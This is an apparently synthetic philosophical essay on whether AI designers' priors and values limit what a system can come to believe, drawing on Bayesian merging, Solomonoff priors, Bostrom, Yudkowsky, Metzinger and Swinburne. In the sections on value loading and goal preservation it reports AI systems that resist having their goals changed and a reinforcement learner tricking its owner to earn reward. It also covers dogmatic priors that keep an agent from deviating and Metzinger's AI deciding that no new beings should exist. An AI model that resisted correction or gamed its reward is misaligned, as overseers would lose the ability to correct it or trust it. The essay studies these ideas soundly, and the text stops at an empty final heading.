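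In a simulation from the QuantEcon lecture, a sceptic starts out expecting heads on 11% of tosses and an optimist on 89%, and both watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart. But dₙ is still 0.23, which means their probabilities for some claim about the long run differ by 23 percentage points. By the lecture's approximation, it would take over 300,000 tosses to reduce that gap to one point. Other researchers therefore study a weaker kind of agreement, which covers only the next observation. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) traces this version to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

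The condition is strict because it applies to long-run frequencies as well as to finite runs of observations. Suppose one reasoner is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both treat every finite run of tosses as possible, so neither will ever see anything it had ruled out. Yet each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other is sure of, and their predictions will always differ. According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), this sort of condition is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient. A designer who builds in a fixed number instead of a range of possibilities may therefore rule out the truth, even if the machine treats every observation as possible.

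The phrase "with Q-probability 1" also limits the result, because it means only that the reasoner with prior Q is certain that the two will converge. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) gives the same Bayesian interpretation, as one forecaster's belief that the two sets of forecasts will come together. If something happens to which that forecaster gave zero probability, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. Sometimes another theorem does, as with QuantEcon's coin. Both reasoners there give zero probability to a frequency of exactly 65%, as they do to any other exact figure, so Blackwell and Dubins's result does not cover the simulation and the lecture has to use a different one.

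The theorem also assumes that both reasoners see the same observations. Two teams that choose different libraries for their machines violate that assumption, even if their priors are sensible.

### Claims that predict the same observations

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about predictions of observations, so it doesn't apply to disagreements about claims that make no difference to what anyone will observe.

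The philosopher Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world might have come into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils, old newspapers and people who "remember" a past that never happened. This hypothesis predicts the same future observations as the ordinary view, so every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1. A machine that started by giving the five-minute world a 90% probability would stay at 90%, and one that started at 1% would stay at 1%. The two machines could make the same predictions from the first day, but their probabilities that the world existed last week would never get any closer.

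Few real disputes are entirely like this, but many are in part. Two historians may expect the same documents to turn up in the archives and still disagree about what a dead king privately intended. A claim about God that implied nothing about what anyone would experience would be another example, although many believers hold that their claims imply a good deal about experience. In such cases the answer depends entirely on the prior, so it matters whether anyone can find a prior that does not simply reflect the designer's opinions.

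### Solomonoff's universal prior

The best-known attempt is due to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. Imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. Treat each program as a hypothesis about how the world produces the observations, and halve a program's weight for every bit of its length. The prior probability of a series of observations x is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

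M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits. Short programs contribute most of the total, so the prior is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

This prior has two advantages over one that a team makes up. It gives some weight to every hypothesis that a program can express, so none of them starts at zero. It can also give different weights to hypotheses that predict the same observations. A program that starts with simple laws and runs them is presumably far shorter than one that has to list every fossil and false memory, so the five-minute world gets very little weight.

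But the length of a program depends on the language. The computer on which we measure length is called the reference machine, and choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints x on machine U. For any two machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The constant is the length of a translator that lets U run programs written for V, and it stays the same however long x is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain how this limits the effect on prediction. If some program generates a sequence of zeros and ones without randomness, Solomonoff's method makes at most a fixed multiple of K wrong predictions about it. A different reference machine can therefore add only a limited number of mistakes, even over an endless sequence.

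Suppose the constant is 100 bits, about the space a computer uses to store a twelve-letter word. Real translators between programming languages are generally much longer. Each bit is a factor of two, so two teams with different reference machines could give the same hypothesis weights that differ by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Canceling a difference that large would take 64 independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 3, or more than 1,400 with a ratio of 1.05.

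This hardly matters for a machine that forecasts the weather from millions of readings a day, but for the bishop's letter it could matter more than all the evidence. If scholars have a dozen clues, each with a ratio of 3, the clues are worth about 19 bits in total. A constant of 100 bits is only an upper limit, and the actual difference between two sensible languages on a given hypothesis may be much smaller. But the mathematics would still allow a team to favour a doctrine by choosing a language with a one-letter command for it.

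Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find a natural reference machine. He supposed that each universal machine simulates others at random, favouring those for which it needs only a short translator, and looked for the stable proportions in which the machines would settle, but none exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

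Solomonoff's method also considers only computable worlds, those whose observations could be generated by a program, possibly one with an element of chance. If some process in nature followed no program, a system using the method would never conclude this. It would keep finding longer programs to fit the record so far, because some program fits any finite record. Someone who thinks God or human free choice acts in ways no program could reproduce will not accept the restriction to computable worlds as a neutral starting point. No one can use the method exactly as Solomonoff defined it, either, because no program can compute its prior. A real system can at best approximate the prior, and its designers have to choose how.

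### An agent that never runs the test

The bound on mistakes applies to a system that only watches and predicts. An agent that acts partly controls what it will see, and Leike and Hutter found that the choice of reference machine can be disastrous for such agents.

Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had proposed in 2000. AIXI uses a universal prior and chooses whatever actions bring the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter showed how to construct, for any policy (a fixed way of behaving) that a program could carry out, a universal prior that makes AIXI stick to that policy. The prior gives most of its weight to a hypothesis in which the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but the agent gets zero reward forever if it deviates. They call this outcome "hell" and the prior "dogmatic", though the proof has nothing to do with religion.

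While the agent conforms, the hell hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary hypotheses. As with the five-minute world, every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of hell never changes. Here the agent could test the hypothesis by deviating. But suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent gives the hell hypothesis a probability of 99.9%. Deviating then has only a 0.1% chance of bringing any reward, so its expected reward is at most 0.001. The agent will conform as long as it expects more reward than that from conforming.

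In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets one bit in three right. Tossing a coin would do better, but the agent never tries it. This requires far less than 100 bits of bias. A 99.9% probability of hell amounts to about ten bits. Ten observations, each twice as likely if there is no hell, would bring the agent back to roughly even odds, but it never makes any of them because it never departs from the policy.

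Leike and Hutter regard the reference machine in their proof as unnatural, and nobody is likely to choose one like it by accident. AIXI also still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it doesn't learn what would happen if it acted differently. Bayesian agents that choose their own actions generally share this problem, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a version of it for any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments.

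One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward. It does well at predicting bits because a threat about the distant future does not deter it. Researchers can also add a component that makes an agent explore, and at least one such agent eventually does nearly as well as possible on average, whatever its reference machine. But it must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the atheists' machine were nearly certain that opening a sealed archive would destroy the documents inside, we might well prefer it to leave the archive shut, and then it would never find out that it was wrong.

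### Why no reasoner starts from nothing

Every prior discussed so far contains somebody's choices. A reasoner can't avoid this by starting with no assumptions and relying only on logic and evidence, because it also needs rules for using them. A short dialogue from 1895 shows why it can't get those rules just by accepting more statements.

In Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). He refuses to accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other (Z), and challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to. Achilles asks him to accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true (C). The Tortoise accepts C, has Achilles write it down, and still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs him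 to accept that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true (D). When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down more than a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

The dialogue was written by Lewis Carroll, the logician who also wrote *Alice in Wonderland*. In their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) call it a classic text in the philosophy of logic and report that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime. The dialogue is usually taken to show that a rule of inference is not another premise. However many sentences are added to the notebook, somebody or something still has to infer Z from A and B.

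Yudkowsky applies this to artificial minds in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). A computer that stores the statements A, B and C will never produce Z unless it also runs a process that adds Z once the others are there. The title refers to the fact that a mind must already be making inferences before any argument can affect it, which is why no argument can persuade a rock. Likewise, storing Bayes' rule in a machine's memory achieves nothing unless the machine already revises its probabilities in that way, and its designers, or the training process they chose, must have made it do so.

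A companion essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), makes the stronger claim that for any argument, however good, some possible mind would not accept it. One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that a trillion bits can specify about two to the trillionth power possible minds, so a statement about all of them has that many chances to be false. This reason is weak because some statements are true of all minds, however many there are. For example, each of those minds can be described in at most a trillion bits.

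His other reason is better. Suppose a mind accepts an argument when a certain transistor outputs +3 volts. We could build a nearly identical mind with a small device that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment, and that mind would not accept the argument. So whether an argument convinces a mind depends on how the mind works as well as on the argument.

It seems right to call such a machine broken, since people who call a proof compelling mean that it would convince anyone who can follow it, and they don't mean to include sabotaged machines. Yudkowsky is arguing against the hope that an AI will have some core of reasonableness that reviews its own code and removes the bad parts. He does not conclude that truth is a matter of taste. If the designers arrange for an AI to review its code, he writes, the reviewer "is just the mind that you created".

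A reader commenting on the essay objected that other code, influenced by real-world data, might write the code that makes such judgements. No human could then trace how that code led back to a programmer's keystrokes. But a process that nobody can trace may still depend on where it started, so the objection does not show that an AI built by someone else would reach the same judgement.

### Using present methods to improve present methods

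In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky argues that some starting points are better than others, even though nobody can start from nothing. To examine his trust in Occam's razor, he asks how well it has worked, whether the universe looks like the kind in which it would work, and how his brain came to use it. He has to answer with his present brain and methods, including Occam's razor. But he thinks examining an assumption with everything one has is very different from refusing to examine it, even if everything one has depends on that assumption.

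This may sound like circular reasoning. Yudkowsky's example of the bad kind is a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one stating that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing connects the ink with any helium, so it would be a miracle if the figure were right. It is also circular to trust learning from experience because it has worked before, but we can explain how that method came to fit the world, since natural selection would soon have removed animals that expected the opposite of what usually happened. Yudkowsky grants that the brain's origins also give specific reasons for doubt, because our ancestors' brains did not evolve to do mathematics.

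The approach works well when the reasoner's own standards reveal the mistake. The atheists' machine corrected its opinion of the monks because it already accepted confirmed entries as a sign of honesty. Yudkowsky thinks people give up a religion in a similar way. While still believing, they notice that their prayers go unanswered or that a doctrine makes no sense on its own terms. Converts to a religion often describe a growing doubt about their secular outlook while they still held it.

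Evidence corrects a designer's assumptions less effectively when the methods for weighing it hide the mistake. Yudkowsky imagines beings who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing. When asked why they keep using this method, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their standards is a good reason to expect it to work next time. They still endorse the method after examining it with all the reasoning available to them.

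Yudkowsky concedes that most randomly generated minds would probably be wrong, even after settling into a consistent view of themselves, but he replies that we were not generated at random. A reader commenting on *Created Already In Motion* objects that having to start somewhere does not show that we started in the right place. This objection seems fair if Yudkowsky's argument is taken as a reply to someone who doubts all reasoning. He offers a way to continue from our starting point, but no proof to anyone who rejects it. His hope in 2001 that a mature AI would discover its makers' preconceptions likewise depends on the AI starting with methods good enough to expose them.

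Designers do not pick an AI's methods at random either. If a model treated patterns as likely to reverse, it would predict the next word badly, and pretraining would correct it. So both teams' language models would probably learn that patterns tend to continue, whatever the teams believed. But training corrects a wrong assumption only if it leads to wrong predictions about the training text. If the devout team's library consists of books that present the monastery's register as reliable, a model that treats it as reliable will predict those books very well, even if the register is wrong.

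## Do the values given to a system restrict what it can come to believe?

A final value is something a system pursues for its own sake. Final values make no predictions, so evidence can't contradict them the way it can contradict a false belief about the monastery's register. Suppose the devout team builds a machine to increase attendance at prayers, and the atheists build one to increase visits to the public library. Both machines could learn every fact about the town without discovering anything wrong with either goal. So a machine may keep its designers' values long after evidence has corrected the factual mistakes it got from them. Whether those values also restrict what the machine believes depends partly on how the machine acquired them.

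### Four ways to load values

The value-loading problem is partly a matter of timing. An unintelligent machine may be unable to represent anything as complicated as human welfare, but one far more capable than any person may be able to resist attempts to change what it wants.

Programmers might write the values down explicitly. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so needs a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. A programmer who defines happiness as pleasure must then define pleasure, and so on down to the computer's basic operations. Values written this way carry over most of the designers' outlook. A devout team might count closeness to God as part of happiness, an atheist team would leave it out, and neither machine would have any reason to reconsider. Even so, the machine gets what its designers wrote,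 which may not be what they believe. Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, even if the program fits badly with what people intended.

With reinforcement learning, people reward the machine for behaviour they like and never have to state their values. They may reward things without noticing that they like them, so the machine can learn attitudes that its designers would not have thought to write down. It can also fail to learn the values they meant to teach. *Superintelligence 21*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of an owner who keeps calling an AI's good actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to value hearing the word, and would then have a reason to trick the owner into saying it.

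A value learner would treat the word as a clue to something else that it cares about. Tricking the owner would gain it nothing, because the trick would only make the clue less reliable. Such a machine has a probability for each way the world might be, and for each set of values that might be correct in that world. It takes the action a with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σ P(w | a) × Σ P(V | w) × V(w)

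The first sum is over possible worlds w and the second is over possible sets of values V, and V(w) is the score that V gives to w. Suppose a town can afford either a hospital or a chapel, and the machine is 70% sure that "good", as its owners use the word, means relieving pain and 30% sure that it means closeness to God. If the hospital scores 10 on the first reading and 2 on the second, its expected value is 7.6. If the chapel scores 1 and 9, its expected value is 3.4. If the machine then learns enough about its owners to reverse the two probabilities, the hospital's expected value falls to 4.4 and the chapel's rises to 6.6, so a factual discovery changes what the machine tries to do.

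The designers still choose which values the machine considers, and Cromwell's rule applies here too, so the machine can never learn a set of values that started with zero probability. They also choose what the machine tries to work out from its clues. One proposal, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, uses the values that a particular simulated person would report if he had enormous computing power to help him think. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would use what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more and thought better. Under Bostrom's "Hail Mary" proposal, the AI would adopt whatever some other AI elsewhere in the universe values. This would reflect very little of the designers' outlook, but few designers would be happy to accept whatever values the AI ended up with.

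The last route, motivational scaffolding, gives a machine simple temporary goals at first. Once the machine's concepts can represent the values its designers want, the designers replace the temporary goals with those values. The designers' outlook enters at that point, though the machine will have formed its concepts while pursuing other goals.

*Superintelligence 20* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks Bostrom makes all this look harder than it is. An AI that could manipulate people would need to understand what they consider moral, and Davis doesn't see why it would then be difficult to make the AI follow that morality. He suggests picking some admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't change their minds, and telling it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

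Davis was right that AI systems could understand human morals, since today's language models learn a great deal about them from ordinary text. But a system can understand morals without following them, just as a con artist can understand honesty. Someone also has to choose the admirable dead people whose standards the system should follow, and a devout team would probably choose more saints than a team of atheists would.

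### Why a machine might keep its goals but correct its beliefs

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, implies that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily drop a silly goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing disease. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple machine that may lack the memory for a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not about how easily designers can install the goal they want.

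A second argument is that a machine has a reason to protect whatever goal it has. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagines a machine that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The machine has a reason to resist because it can foresee that its altered self would destroy books, which is terrible by its present standards. Bostrom calls the protection of final goals "goal-content integrity". He adds that it does not extend to subgoals, which an intelligent machine will routinely revise as it learns.

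Under this argument, a system can still revise its factual beliefs. Suppose the devout team's machine can either ring bells or print leaflets. It estimates a 60% chance that the townspeople respond to bells, in which case bells would bring 100 people to prayers and leaflets 20. Otherwise, bells would bring nobody and leaflets 80. The expected attendance is 60 for bells and 44 for leaflets, so the machine plans to ring the bells. But if it could first find out for certain how the townspeople respond, expected attendance would rise to 92 (60% of 100 plus 40% of 80). It therefore has a strong reason to find out whether it is wrong about bells. It would, however, refuse to have its goal changed to filling the library, because it calculates that attendance at prayers would then fall.

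The same reasoning applies to the question of whether God exists. A machine given the goal of filling churches could conclude that there is no God and keep filling them, and the atheists' machine could become convinced that God exists and still send people to the library.

Goal and belief are harder to separate when the goal refers to God. Suppose the devout team tells its machine to do God's will, and the machine later concludes that there is a 99% chance that God does not exist. If no action does God's will in a world without God, all actions score the same there, so only the 1% chance that God exists affects what the machine does. It would pray, fast and give alms as if it were certain that God exists. The goal would not restrict its belief, but nobody could tell what it believed by watching it. If it ruled God out, its goal would no longer refer to anything. Bostrom mentions that an agent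 whose picture of the world changes may have to translate its goal into new terms, and its designers may not have left instructions for this.

Goal preservation has exceptions too. Bostrom lists several, including an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, and one whose final goals include becoming more compassionate. People often let their values change. Some, for example, decide to have a child expecting to love it in a way they do not yet love children. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 20* asks why AI systems should fit the model of an agent that maximizes a fixed score any better than people do. The question is fair for trained systems, since nobody wrote a utility function into them. The argument for goal preservation applies to a consistent maximizer, and the goals of a machine might well change if they are vague or conflicting.

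### Who would overrule the code?

In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that any decision by an AI to delete the values its makers gave it would have to result from its original code and whatever that code made it learn. He is responding to the common objection that an AI able to rewrite its own code would simply delete those values.

In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that people imagine a ghost inside the machine that reads the program and decides whether it likes it. One of his examples is a beginner whose program printed a total before calculating it, and who thought the computer should see the right order and rearrange the lines. A reader points out that some programming languages can handle such lines in any order, but only because somebody designed them to. Yudkowsky's other example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997.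 Like Samuel's draughts program, it played better than its makers without a ghost to choose its moves.

This is a good reply to the idea that an AI would throw off its values merely because it was intelligent and free to do so. It doesn't show that the AI will keep the values its designers intended, because their code may do something they didn't expect. It also doesn't rule out an AI that revises its values for good reasons, if its design or training makes it responsive to them. Those who think there are moral truths can say that intelligence itself makes an AI responsive to such reasons.

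### Could a machine outgrow its designers' morals?

Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes. Suppose they are correct, that reason can discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, and that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it. Then a machine whose only initial goal was to count sand might work out that cruelty is wrong and begin to care about avoiding it. If it were intelligent enough, it would end up with the same morals no matter who had built it.

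David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), connects the issue to a disagreement between Hume and Kant. If Hume was right that reason does not determine what we should ultimately want, a very intelligent machine could keep any values. But a more rational machine might be more moral if Kant was right that moral requirements follow from reason.

Some philosophers argue that a superintelligence might turn out to be superethical. They start from a premise Bostrom accepts, that human values are too complicated to write down in advance, so the machine must learn its final goals. Learning them requires reasoning about which goals fit together and which conflict. A superintelligence would also see that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, since it might share goals with its copies, its later versions, and the people it learns from. Its reasoning about what to want could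 therefore become impartial, and so ethical. Peter Railton, in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common root. If they do, engineers could not easily remove a system's ability to respond to ethical considerations without damaging its ability to respond to evidence.

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) argue that the usual case for superintelligence threatening humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will escape human control seems to require general intelligence like that of people, who can think about their own goals. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given. A machine that could think about anything except whether its goal made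 sense would lack an important ability, and it isn't obvious that it could outwit people who can question their own goals.

Bostrom anticipates such objections. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man might still plan very well for the other six days. Likewise, a machine could be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand moral facts, or it could understand them but have some other desire strong enough to override them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses that his replies rely on the claim that designers *could* build a machine with such overwhelming and stable goals. *Superintelligence 9* similarly reads him as claiming only that high intelligence may not bring true beliefs in every domain.

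These replies save the thesis as a claim about what is possible, but they support it less well as a forecast. A machine that is brilliant at science but morally blind may be possible even if training doesn't usually produce one. Müller and Cannon need to show more than that a general intelligence can examine its goals, because it might examine them by the standards it already has and find them satisfactory, as the atheists' machine did when it reviewed its books.

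A machine might also come to believe moral truths without acting on them, as people do when they agree that they should give more to charity but don't. If the same is true of machines, values that designers build in securely will control what a machine does but not what it concludes about morality. The prayer machine could conclude that filling the library would be better for everyone and still keep ringing its bells.

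### Whose universe does the theory assume?

In *Deep Atheism and AI Risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that distrust of bare intelligence is part of a wider view of the universe, which he finds above all in Yudkowsky's writings. He calls this view "deep atheism". It goes further than ordinary atheism, which denies that there is a God, and holds that we shouldn't trust nature, tradition, parents or intelligence to be good without evidence.

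As Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning, if a perfect God made everything, we have a reason to expect goodness even where we can't see it. Without such a God, what exists and what ought to exist are independent, or "orthogonal". Most ways the world could be won't match any particular idea of what is good, so we should expect the world to be indifferent to our ideas of goodness until evidence shows otherwise. On this view, intelligence is just another part of nature, able to find the best route to a goal but not to supply a new one.

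Carlsmith does not think this argument for pessimism is a proof, because it depends on what one values and evidence can quickly outweigh it. When shaking a box of sand, someone who values only sandcastles should expect disappointment, but someone who only wants there to be no sandcastles will nearly always be pleased. He also challenges moral realists, arguing that if moral truths have no effect on nature, we have no reason to think our intuitions track them. If they do reach us through reason, aliens and AIs should agree with us about morality once they are intelligent enough, as they presumably would about mathematics. He thinks many realists take a position in between, in which an AI would know the good but might rebel against it, as the demons did. He grants that his own deepest moral experiences feel more like perceiving something than inventing it.

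A theory can suit its author's view of God and still be true, just as the ring structure of benzene can be right even though Kekulé said it came to him in a dream. Theists can accept the orthogonality thesis, and the tradition of the fallen angels describes great intelligence without goodness. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) observes that someone could believe fervently in God and still think the universe hostile, citing C. S. Lewis in his grief. Nielsen is an atheist but calls himself an "optimistic cosmist" because he finds it remarkable that a universe indifferent to us allows small creatures to understand it and make parts of it friendly.

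Designers' metaphysics could still affect how free a machine is to change its mind about morality. A team that believes God made reason to find the good might let its machine revise its own values, expecting it to improve. A team of deep atheists would more likely try to fix the values in advance, or at least the method for learning them.

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, warn that if evolution shaped our moral beliefs for survival rather than truth, an AI system that learns human values from us may copy the distortions. They favour something like a parliament, in which several moral theories each have some influence. Someone would still have to decide which theories to include.

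### How values can bend belief anyway

A designer can restrict belief most directly by giving a machine the goal of holding a certain belief or staying ignorant of something. Bostrom notes that an agent may prefer less knowledge if its final goals involve not knowing certain facts. A machine whose final goal is to remain certain that God exists would have a reason to avoid books by atheists, and Omohundro's argument implies that it would protect this goal from change, as it would any other.

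More ordinary goals affect which questions a machine investigates. In the standard model, information never has negative value, but it has no value if it could not change any decision. The library machine has no reason to investigate the Resurrection unless the answer would affect library visits. Bostrom adds that gathering and storing information takes time and effort. He compares this to the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. If the library machine starts with its makers' opinion of the Resurrection, it may keep that opinion indefinitely because it never needs a better one.

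Values also determine how much evidence is enough to accept a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis have to judge how serious a mistake would be. In the example of the bishop's letter, the devout team might consider it nine times worse to reject a genuine letter than to accept a forgery. If p is the probability that the letter is genuine, rejecting it has an expected loss of 9p and accepting it a loss of 1 − p, so their machine should accept the letter whenever p is above 10%. If the atheists weigh the two mistakes the other way round, their machine should accept it only when p is above 90%. If both machines put the probability at 50%, the devout team's would accept the letter and the atheists' would reject it.

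The choice of threshold can affect what the machines come to believe, as well as what they announce. Each machine may stop testing once it has a verdict, and then neither will discover a mistake that one more test of the ink would have revealed. It is therefore better for a machine to report its probability as well as its verdict, so that people with other values can apply their own threshold.

A machine's goal can also influence its concepts. If the prayer machine counts attendance and has little memory, it may never distinguish believers from people who come for the singing. It could then be unable to consider whether the town's faith had grown, even with ten years of accurate attendance records.

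### Metzinger's benevolent AI

Designers who give a machine exactly the values they intended may still dislike what it concludes from them. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that knows far more than we do, reasons better about ethics and fully respects the values people originally gave it. Its goal is to do what is best for all sentient beings, and it has no programming error.

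The machine knows that its makers value happiness. It studies conscious life and finds that biological creatures almost never experience more joy than suffering. It also finds that suffering is more than the negative of happiness, because a suffering creature urgently needs its state to change. People already partly recognise this when they treat helping someone in agony as more urgent than making a contented person happier. The machine infers that its makers have an even higher value that they never stated, which is to minimise suffering. It reasons that nobody can suffer from not existing, and concludes that it would be better if no more conscious beings came into existence. It expects people to disagree because evolution gave them an "existence bias" that makes them cling to life whatever it is like. Metzinger presents this as a thought experiment, and neither predicts that it will happen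 nor defends the machine's conclusion.

The conclusion is novel and the machine endorses it, but it probably still depends on the programmers. The finding that lives contain more suffering than joy depends on how the machine weighs the two, even though it looks like a fact. Suppose a life has 100 pleasant hours and 40 equally intense painful ones. If an hour of pain counts the same as an hour of pleasure, the balance is +60, and if it counts three times as much, the balance is −20. The sign changes at a weight of 2.5, and measuring brains will not settle which weight is correct. If a devout team had taught its machine to regard each life as a gift from God, the machine could have all the same evidence and not reach Metzinger's conclusion.

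The appeal to existence bias has some force, because if evolution would have made us fond of life even if it were not worth living, then by Vavova's test our fondness is weak evidence that it is. But people also judge their lives by particular things, such as their children or their work, and a machine that dismissed all such testimony as bias would lose most of its evidence about how lives go. Its makers are also surer that human life should continue than that suffering outweighs everything else, so they might take the machine's conclusion as a sign that it had misread their values.

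Davis writes that he would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided to think about morality for itself. An AI guided by the morality of 1700 might well have defended the slave trade, though it would not have tried to end human life.

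## Could an AI work out for itself whether a religion is true?

If there is no God, a team that teaches its machine to regard every life as a gift from God has taught it something false. Evidence can correct many such mistakes, so perhaps the machine could also find out whether its makers were right about God. But some people would say that no machine can have a religious belief.

### Could a machine be religious?

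According to one theological argument for this view, thinking is the work of an immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines, so a machine can't think about God or anything else. Turing rejected every part of this argument, but he also tried to answer it in theological terms. He thought it seriously limited God's power, since an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, perhaps after a mutation had given it a good enough brain, and could do the same for a machine. People who built thinking machines would not usurp God's power any more than parents do, because they would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing admitted that theological arguments did not impress him much, whatever they supported, and recalled that people had once quoted the Bible against Copernicus's theory.

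Turing's reply shows at most that God could give a machine a soul. A believer can accept this and still think God never does. *God, souls, and Turing* argues that the objection is much stronger than Turing thought.

Even so, theology may be more open to religious machines than evolutionary accounts of religion are. Jews and Christians believe in a God who seeks out creatures that can respond to him. If he approached human beings because they are conscious, understand one another and can tell right from wrong, he might also approach a machine that had the same qualities. Pope Francis suggested in a 2014 homily that the Church should not turn away a Martian who asked for baptism.

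Evolutionary explanations of religion give less reason to expect a religious machine. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar traces religion to activities such as trance dancing, singing and eating together, which release the brain's natural painkillers and strengthen the bonds within a group. Doctrines came much later, when people began to live in communities too large for everyone to know everyone else. A machine has no such body chemistry and no community to live in, so even a conscious one might never develop anything like human religion.

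Science fiction often features robots that reason their way to religion. In Isaac Asimov's story "Reason" (1941), a robot called Cutie, who works on a space station, can't believe that creatures as feeble as humans made it. Cutie concludes that its creator is the station's energy converter, which it calls the Master. When two engineers assemble another robot in front of it, Cutie replies that they only put together parts the Master had made. Cutie's religion is a novel conclusion that the robot endorses, but it is false.

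If Dunbar is right, Cutie has only the intellectual part of a religion. But people can judge whether a religious claim is true without practising the religion, as many atheists and converts have done. A machine might be able to do the same.

### God as a hypothesis

The philosopher Richard Swinburne has argued for decades that evidence can support theism, the hypothesis that there is a God. He uses Bayes' rule, so a machine that reasons with probabilities could check every step. In *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse*, Swinburne (2012) defines God as an everlasting person who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. His evidence is the universe itself, including its "fine-tuning", meaning that its laws and starting conditions fall within the very narrow limits that intelligent life requires.

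Swinburne thinks a hypothesis is more probable if it leads us to expect the evidence, if its rivals do not, and if it is simple. We also ask whether it fits what we already know. For example, a detective has more reason to suspect someone who has committed similar crimes. But if a hypothesis is meant to explain almost everything, there is hardly any other knowledge for it to fit, so its prior probability depends almost entirely on its simplicity.

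He doubts that anyone can give exact figures. But a critic, Jeremy Gwiazda, asked for a set of numbers that would make God more probable than not, and Swinburne (2011), in *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, supplied one. Theism has a prior of 0.01, and if God exists, there is a probability of 1/2 that he would make a universe like ours. The rival explanations, which Jäger (2017), in *Religious Experience and the Probability of Theism*, takes from Swinburne's main book, are that many gods or a limited god made the universe (0.0005), that it grew out of a physical starting state without any god (0.00001), and that it has no explanation (smaller still). Each rival would make a universe like ours certain. The priors are all low because Swinburne thinks it was most probable that nothing would exist at all, a possibility that the evidence rules out. The result is

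P(God | universe) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.0005 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.91

The table shows what happens if a designer changes one or two of these numbers and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to Swinburne's numbers | Probability that God exists |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| The godless starting state gets the same prior as God, 0.01 | 32% |
| God would make such a universe with a probability of 1/100 | 16% |
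| God and the godless starting state exchange priors | 0.05% |

All four machines would have the same evidence and do the sum correctly.

The answer can just as easily favour God. Jäger discusses an objection by Winfried Löffler, who starts with a prior of 0.01 that God exists and a probability of 0.01 that God would make this universe. If the probability that the universe exists without God is 0.0001, the probability that God exists comes out at 50%. If it is a hundred times smaller, the result is 99%. Jäger thinks this is too good to be true. Swinburne concludes in his book only that God is about as probable as not before we consider religious experience, but Jäger finds little independent argument there for stopping at that figure.

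### How simple is God?

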